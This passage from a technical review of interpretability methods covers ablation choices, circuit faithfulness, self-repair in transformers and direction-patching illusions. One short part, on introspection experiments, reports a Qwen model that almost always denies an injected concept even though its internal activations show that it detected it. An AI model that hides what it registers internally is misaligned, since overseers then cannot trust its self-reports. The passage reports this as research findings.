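Mean ablation has the same weakness. It would replace the last number with 0, which gives an error of 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, again averaging 2. The researcher would detect the mistake by using squared error, because the loss rises from 4 in the original model to 6 after resampling and 5 after mean ablation.

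Researchers can also compare the ablated model's output with the original model's output instead of the correct answer. Resampling changes the output in half of the cases, so the false explanation would fail. Li and Janson choose this kind of comparison partly because the ablated model can then never score better than the original.

Redwood's researchers used the average loss because part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and they did not want an explanation to have to account for every random error. For example, when one neuron represents two features, one will sometimes be mistaken for the other. Scrubbing can move these errors to different inputs while keeping their average effect on the loss about the same. This tolerance is intentional, but it also lets better results on some inputs offset worse results on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual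 inputs and being particularly cautious when the original model performs poorly.

An explanation can also pass because it is too vague. Quicksort and mergesort are different procedures for sorting a list, but they give the same result. If a researcher says only that part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing cannot show which procedure that part uses. Two procedures that agree on every test input may also behave differently on other inputs.

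A comment on the post suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive one demanding prediction from an explanation, namely that the permitted swaps will not change the average result. A false explanation can imply a true prediction, so passing the test does not prove the explanation, but failing is much more informative because it means the explanation implies a false prediction.

### Retesting three published circuits

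Miller and colleagues examined how far the choice of ablation affects the reported quality of a circuit. They list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths;
- which value to insert;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
- whether to remove the clean signal or restore it;
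- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices in the same way.

Their main test case was the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers, Kevin Wang and colleagues, had measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with their means over prompts containing three different names, and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one detail at a time:

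| Change | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using means | lower, but only clearly so when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | much higher |

The first change is a problem for the circuit because Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit. Removing these extra connections raised the score, so their net effect in the full model must be to lower the logit difference.

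The last change can affect the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Results also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. These extreme scores arise when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they urge researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average. Errors that cancel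 in the average can therefore make a real circuit look more accurate than it is, just as they can for a toy explanation.

They found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model with four attention layers. When they ablated its connections, the circuit scored significantly better with mean ablation than with resampling. The researchers who found this circuit had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues think those researchers might have trusted their circuit much less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used mean ablation.

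The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in the open model Pythia 2.8B. Mean ablating the whole model left its accuracy near 33%, the same as guessing among the three sports. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because every donor prompt named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% when only the rest of the model was resampled. This was a harder test because the circuit had to overcome false information from the rest of the model, not just work without correct information. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

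### Whether the ablation determines the task

Miller and colleagues checked their results against a known answer using tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from written instructions. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model needs the information about positions that a connection carries from the input to an attention head. Because the positions are the same for every input, resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, which makes the connection appear unnecessary. The connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

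An earlier study had defined a model's correct circuit using zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resampling and had all three methods operate on connections. All three then perfectly recovered the correct circuits in this model and in a second one, which reverses a sequence.

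They conclude that there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." With zero ablation, the circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts would have to include whatever signals that a name should come next. Means over similar prompts already contain that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name is correct.

This explains the differences between zeros and means well, but it explains the differences between means and resampling over the same prompts less well, since both keep what the prompts have in common and remove what varies. Resampling arguably still sets a different task, as in the sports example, where the circuit has to work despite contrary evidence. But a mean can also change the result for a reason unrelated to the task, because later layers respond oddly to a value they have never received.

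### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the best replacement value instead of choosing one in advance. Let M(x) be the model's prediction on prompt x and M(x, a) its prediction when the component's output is set to a. Optimal ablation inserts the constant a* that minimises the expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ].

L is the KL divergence between the ablated and original predictions, and E is the average over the task's prompts. In practice, the constant starts at the mean and is adjusted by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains a network.

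Like zeros, means and random donors, this constant is independent of the current prompt, and Li and Janson prove that no such replacement can do less damage than a*. Resampling inserts values chosen without regard to the prompt, so its expected loss is the average of the losses those values cause. This average cannot be lower than the loss at a*, which is the smallest possible.

They argue from this that other methods inflate a component's importance. If two ablations remove all of the component's information and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from the missing information. They attribute it to spoofing, a term they also use for putting the model into an incoherent state.

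For the head that adds 4 to the correct name, the optimal constant does no better than the mean, because neither can favour the right name on every prompt. But for the component that outputs +1 or −1, where later layers use only the absolute value, substituting the mean of 0 changes the network's output and substituting 1 does not, so optimal ablation gives the component an importance of zero. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal if later computation is linear and the loss is the squared difference between outputs. They therefore describe their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

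They compared the methods on every attention head and multilayer perceptron in GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task.

| Ablation | Average loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Altered version of the same prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

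By their definition, spoofing accounted for more than 80% of the typical effect of resampling and two thirds of the effect of mean ablation. The optimal constant also gave the ranking of components closest to that from altered prompts, with a correlation of 0.91.

The gap persisted in searches for whole circuits. Among the best circuits of 1,000 connections found with each method, replacing all other connections' values with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using values from altered prompts, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than resampling.

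Manually identified circuits also compared better with alternatives under optimal ablation. On the Mary-and-John task, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% below that of Wang and colleagues' circuit. With the other ablations, searches found smaller circuits whose losses were 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their measure, since the manual circuits came from careful study of the mechanism. But Miller and colleagues' results might give reason to doubt those circuits, and someone who doubts them could read the same numbers as a sign that the measure is too lenient.

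They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, using an optimal constant instead of noise on the subject's tokens. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For groups of layers centred on 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply.

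### What the best constant leaves open

An optimised constant may be a value the component never produces. Li and Janson allow this because their only criterion is whether later layers respond sensibly. By that criterion, an unfamiliar value can be better than a familiar one that pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

They accept that the search may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but consider this unlikely for complex tasks because a model with many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are a reason for caution, since a method that trained its patches to produce a particular answer often relied on those pathways. A single constant has much less freedom than such a patch because it cannot vary with the prompt. But a circuit search that tunes constants for all the excluded components, while also choosing which components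 to exclude, has considerably more freedom than a single constant.

The dropout example shows a limitation that remains even with a natural constant. A search for the optimal constant would choose zero or something at least as good, so M2 would seem to matter very little. Someone who wants to know what the model did cannot assume that the smallest possible effect is the true one.

Li and Janson also acknowledge that some components may have no neutral value, in which case even the best constant passes some misleading information to later layers. They do not claim that "importance" has one correct definition.

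### Random donors, and newer models

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values by measuring four models' performance on general text or images rather than on a chosen task. They replaced randomly selected attention neurons in steps of 10% until they had replaced them all. Besides zeros, means and resampling, they tried "peak ablation", which sets each neuron to its most common value. The table shows accuracy after they replaced half of the neurons in three of the models.

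| Value inserted | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa (text) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled, random characters | 27.0% | 18.6% | – |
| Resampled, random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | – |
| Resampled, generated text | 17.9% | 16.1% | – |
| Resampled, random pixels | – | – | 39.3% |

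Resampling did the most damage in every column, and also in the fourth model, OPT 1.3B. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons replaced, however, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method, though not the highest accuracy.

These results provide little evidence about resampling between matched prompts. Pochinkov and colleagues took their donors from random characters, random tokens, random pixels or model-generated text, which they note differs from resampling within a task. An activation from random characters is hardly typical. But unnatural donors cannot fully explain the results, because generated text did more damage than random characters in both Mistral and RoBERTa.

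They suggest that most neurons have a resting value, usually near zero, and move away from it when the input contains something relevant. Setting a neuron to a different value would then add noise as well as remove information. This would explain why setting neurons to their peak, mean or zero gave similar results, since most of the neurons they examined had activations distributed symmetrically around zero.

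Experiments on newer models have not settled the dispute. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, to make circuits easier to read. They isolated circuits by setting everything outside them to its mean. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, reports that setting it to zero instead usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss.

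This is the reverse of the result in the compiled transformer, where zero ablation required an extra connection. The choice of reference set may partly explain the difference. Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, so their means did not preserve what the prompts of a particular task have in common.

The replication also presents evidence that these circuits do not reflect the model's real computations, even though they are easy to interpret and perform well. A search over many components can find a set whose ablation errors happen to cancel out, much as they did in the adding program. One safeguard is to run a second search for the subset of excluded components whose ablation raises the loss the most. A circuit that performs well only because the errors cancel should then fail.

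Another 2026 experiment, posted on an online forum, shows how the choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. A researcher working alone trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. One of the autoencoder's features activated when a word or phrase appeared for a second time. To find which attention head drove this feature, the researcher ablated heads on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token.

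| Head | Change in the feature with zeros | Change with means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation alone made head 3 look like the source of the feature, and the researcher had begun to write it up that way. But mean ablation of the same head had no effect on the feature. The obvious interpretation is that the feature depends on a fairly constant contribution from head 3, and that the variation in this contribution from prompt to prompt matters little.

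But the researcher computed the means over the same sequences, every one of which contained a repetition. If head 3's output encodes that something has repeated, its mean may have kept part of that information. Averaging over ordinary text, or resampling from sequences without repetition, would better test whether the feature gets information about repetition from the head. The researcher did not try resampling, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

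### Which value for which question

Much of the dispute disappears once researchers say what they want to learn. The table matches common questions to replacement values.

| Question | Value to insert | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do later layers use anything this component conveys about the prompt? | Its output on other prompts from the task | The size of the effect includes the harm done by false information |
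| How well could the model do without that information? | The optimal constant | A substitute mechanism can hide a component that the model normally uses |
| The same, when later computation is close to linear | The mean over the task's prompts | An unusual mean can help or harm for unrelated reasons |
| Which components distinguish one answer from a particular alternative? | Their outputs on a matched prompt with that alternative | The result may not hold for other alternatives |
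| What does the model need to produce the behaviour from scratch? | Zero, or a mean over general text | Later layers may never have received such a value |

Whether the circuit includes the step of working out that a name comes next depends more on the reference set than on the choice between zeros and means. A mean over Mary-and-John prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, but a mean over general text does not. A researcher who wants the circuit to include that step can therefore use a mean over general text instead of zeros, which are arbitrary for a component whose output is normally far from zero.

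## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

When an experimenter replaces a component's output with another value, every later layer computes its own output from the new value. The measured effect of an ablation therefore includes both the removal of the component and the resulting changes in later layers. In language models, these changes often compensate for part of the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

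### Direct and total effects

A component's output affects the logits by two routes. It stays in the residual stream until the end, and it also changes the outputs of later components. The direct effect includes only the first route, with the outputs of all later components held at their original values. An ablation measures the total effect, which includes both routes.

McGrath and colleagues expected an ablation's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing a useful component should also harm the components that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, they found that the total effect was smaller. Their toy model shows two ways this can happen. In it, a component normally outputs x, and the model outputs x + f, where f comes from a later component.

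- **Erasure:** f is always −x, so the model's output is 0 with or without the first component.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 while x has its normal value and u otherwise, so the model's output is always u.

In both cases the direct effect is u and the total effect is zero. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count both as self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

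If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They had found three heads that copy the correct name to the output, which they called name movers. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, they mean-ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Two of the others attended equally to both names and copied both.

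They guessed that the backups came from training with dropout. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which had been trained without dropout. They resample-ablated each layer on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

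Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused part of the repair.

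### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with no other components after it:

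change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the model's last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been increasing it.

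Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair offset 60% of a head's direct effect and rescaling offset 30%, rescaling would account for half of the self-repair. They advise treating the 30% as a rough indication.

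Rescaling explains less in two studies from 2026. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute to rescaling at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They swapped activations between closely matched prompts, which should shrink the residual stream very little.

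### Normal machinery or a by-product?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. The rescaling result made them suspect that many cases of self-repair were side effects of putting the model into a state it was never trained to handle.

They traced another part of self-repair to neurons that normally cancel some of a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

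They also considered a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer that each layer refines. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it removes the signal that would activate the others. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. The backup heads also started copying names on the Mary-and-John task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But the network did not seem to compensate for the ablation of heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token.

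Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensation switches on after a loss or is already present. They used four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal gradually, using a dose λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

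A backup that switched on only after a loss would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. For 52 of them it was negative, so their contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Because all these doses lie between values that the neurons take on real prompts, the compensation is not just a reaction to extreme inputs. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern.

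This result comes mainly from one task, and the test does not rule out other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose outputs were related to words for truth or falsity, so the share with negative slopes may differ among other units.

Their scale also shows how arbitrary an ablation can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. Mean ablation sets it to the midpoint, 5, which is a dose of 0 on both statements. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is five times as far from the midpoint as either natural value. On the true statement this is a dose of −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. The dose on the false statement is +5, so the ablation strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

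Gong and colleagues provide evidence that the backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 whose removal disturbed the model most like removing the name movers did. They then ranked heads by how much more each mattered after the name movers were removed. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they removed the other sets instead, the average score was 0.40.

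These results suggest that the backup heads respond to the absence of a particular signal, and that they do so within the network's normal operating range. The results do not explain why training produces these responses. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, so networks benefit from having substitutes.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Self-repair is an instance of an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual account, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a standard counterexample, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock alone would have broken it. By this test, neither rock caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway.

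Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. We can model both cases with an output that is 1 if component A or component B is active. Both components are normally active in the redundant pair, while in the backup pair B becomes active only when A is off.

| Ablated | B in the redundant pair | B in the backup pair | Output of either pair |
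|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who ablates one component at a time and checks only the output would conclude that neither A nor B matters in either pair. Mueller writes that ablating A alone would reveal its effect in the backup case, but this is true only if B only partly replaces A.

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests searching step by step for sets of components, using more varied prompts, and activating components that are normally inactive as well as ablating active ones.

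Wang and colleagues had already tried such a search, removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. When they chose the heads at random, the two differed little. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit was missing components that the model could use.

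Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single components in the intact model can reliably distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They instead remove a known set of components, then look for others whose ablation now has a larger effect. This works for the backup pair if the experimenter already suspects A. It helps less when no component stands out enough to remove first.

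It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one still has a measurable effect.

### Links that do not form a chain

Mueller's second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

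The same thing can happen in a network with three activations:

B = A

output = 1 − A + B.

When A is 1, B and the output are both 1. Setting B to 0 lowers the output to 0. Setting A to 0 makes B 0 too, but the output stays at 1. A researcher who traced the circuit backwards from the output would find that the output depends on B and that A determines B, and might wrongly conclude that ablating A would change the output.

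Dropping every component that doesn't affect the output can also leave parts of a circuit unexplained. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computed that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome. The new search found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. It also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the choice of test prompts more than the general mechanism.

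### When a patch changes the answer and an ablation does not

A large patching effect and a small ablation effect may look like self-repair, but they can occur even if no other component responds. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model that adds up its components' contributions and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Let c be a component's contribution. Then

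effect of a patch = c on the donor prompt − c on the current prompt

effect of an ablation = −c on the current prompt.

The donor's value appears only in the first line, so neither effect limits the size of the other. The simplest version of Khemais's example has two components.

| Run | First component | Second component | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
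| Current prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | no |
| Current prompt, first component patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Current prompt, first component ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |

Patching either component changes the answer, but ablating either one leaves it at "no". The ablation still moves the total from −1 to −0.5, so a researcher who also records the total will see that the component matters.

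Khemais found a weaker version of this gap in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of one multilayer perceptron changed the answer on 85% of test pairs, with a median recovery of 1.04. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's weights left 57% of answers correct, so the ablation did considerable damage, but less than the patching result might suggest.

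### Plateaus and sensitive directions

Researchers have also changed activations gradually to see whether later layers treat artificial states like natural ones. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. When the prompts were similar, one with "a cloud of mist" and the other with "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

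On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were almost absent in untrained models, became sharper during training, and were sharper in larger models. An artificial activation inside a stable region has nearly the same effect as the natural ones around it, but a slightly larger change can have a much larger effect. These jumps need not conflict with the straight lines found by Ahmad and colleagues, who changed only one or two neurons between closely matched statements.

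Later layers are also more sensitive to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned early activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded how far they could turn them before late activations changed by a set amount. Some directions represented a concept, such as gender or wealth, and were differences between average activations on contrasting prompts. They also tested mixtures of two directions. Let r₁ and r₂ be the changes along each direction, as fractions of the change needed to reach the threshold along that direction alone. They found that mixtures reached the threshold when

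r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, and if p is larger, the model is less sensitive to mixtures than to the original directions. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for concept directions, but about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which activations vary most. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to move the activation only about 5% further than either direction alone to have the same effect.

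Random directions can therefore be a misleading comparison for other interventions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) describes a dispute over sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size, so the reconstruction errors seemed unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim later compared the errors with more realistic changes and found that the errors' effects were not unusually large.

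### When the model reports the intervention

Some experiments test whether a model can detect the intervention itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey obtained a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracting those on a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector in some trials but not in others, and asked whether the model noticed one. Models sometimes reported an injection and named the concept correctly, and they did so before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

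Naming an injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer can simply make the model output "bread". The study therefore scores detection separately and also measures how often the model reports an injection when there was none. It found that the concept vectors explained 44% of the variation in detection rates across 500 concepts.

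The added vector might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection cannot rule this out. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) includes experiments that add the vector only to the tokens of one sentence. A general tendency to answer "yes" would not let a model identify which sentence had changed.

A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, but its residual stream contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which the model reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports increased by only 0.6%.

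The document also made the model better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits. A general tendency to report injections would not produce this improvement.

These results make it harder to interpret experiments that steer a model and then observe what it writes. The added vector may change the behaviour under study, but the model may also be reacting to the disturbance itself, and how strongly it reacts can depend on the prompt.

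## Patching a direction: an illusion and the reply to it

The patches described so far mostly replace whole components or individual activations. But a network can store a piece of information in a combination of many neurons, each of which also has other functions. To swap only that information, an experimenter has to patch a direction in activation space.

### Swapping one coordinate

A direction v is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, scaled so that v has length 1. Multiplying the activation h by these weights and adding up the results gives v · h, the activation's coordinate along v. The patch moves this coordinate to its value in the donor run and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged:

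patched h = h + (v · h_donor − v · h) v.

Patching a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 for that neuron and zeros elsewhere.

The network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 shows the advantage of patching along a direction. Patching h₁ alone from (1, 1) into (0, 1) left the answer at "false". Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) instead raises the coordinate 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ from 0 to 1, because this coordinate equals the first input, apart from rounding. The patch adds (0.94, 0.34) to the state (−0.34, 0.94) and gives (0.60, 1.28), the network's natural state on (1, 1). The output is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

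### Learning which direction to patch

Nobody can read such a direction off the weights of a language model. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to learn it from examples:

1. State a hypothesis, for example that the model stores the order of two names as a single variable. The hypothesis predicts the answer after this variable is swapped between any two prompts.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation space.
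3. Run the model on two prompts and rotate both activations. Replace one or more coordinates of the current activation with the donor's, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, then test the rotation on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). They found a subspace, or group of directions, for each inner comparison, and patching these subspaces gave the predicted answer every time.

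As noted earlier, Grant and colleagues found that the search's patches diverge from natural activations, and Liu and Chen found that the search can select a direction the model doesn't normally use.

### The illusion in three dimensions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with one input, x, and three activations:

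h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals x. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could change the output but is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Now patch from x = 1 into x = −1 along the sum of the first two axes, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The coordinate v · h is 1/√2 in the donor run and −1/√2 in the current one, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0):

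(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

output = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

This is the donor's output, although h₃ still has its old value of −1. The two runs differ along v only because h₁ differs. But v has components along both h₁ and h₂, so the patch also changes h₂, which affects the output.

| Patched from x = 1 into x = −1 | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
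| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The same patch works for any two inputs. An experimenter who tried only this direction would conclude that it carries x to the output, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They also prove that an equal mixture of the two kinds of direction has the strongest effect. If v makes an angle α with the first axis, the patch changes h₂ by cos α sin α times the difference in x between the two inputs. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference. Because h₂ has a weight of 2 here, the output then changes by the full difference.

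### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small with pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "Mary and John" changed to "John and Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the copying heads in later layers attend to the other name. A patch that flips this signal should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

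They trained one direction on the hidden activations of the multilayer perceptron in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. They trained another on the residual stream just after that layer. They tested both on names, places and a sentence template not used in training.

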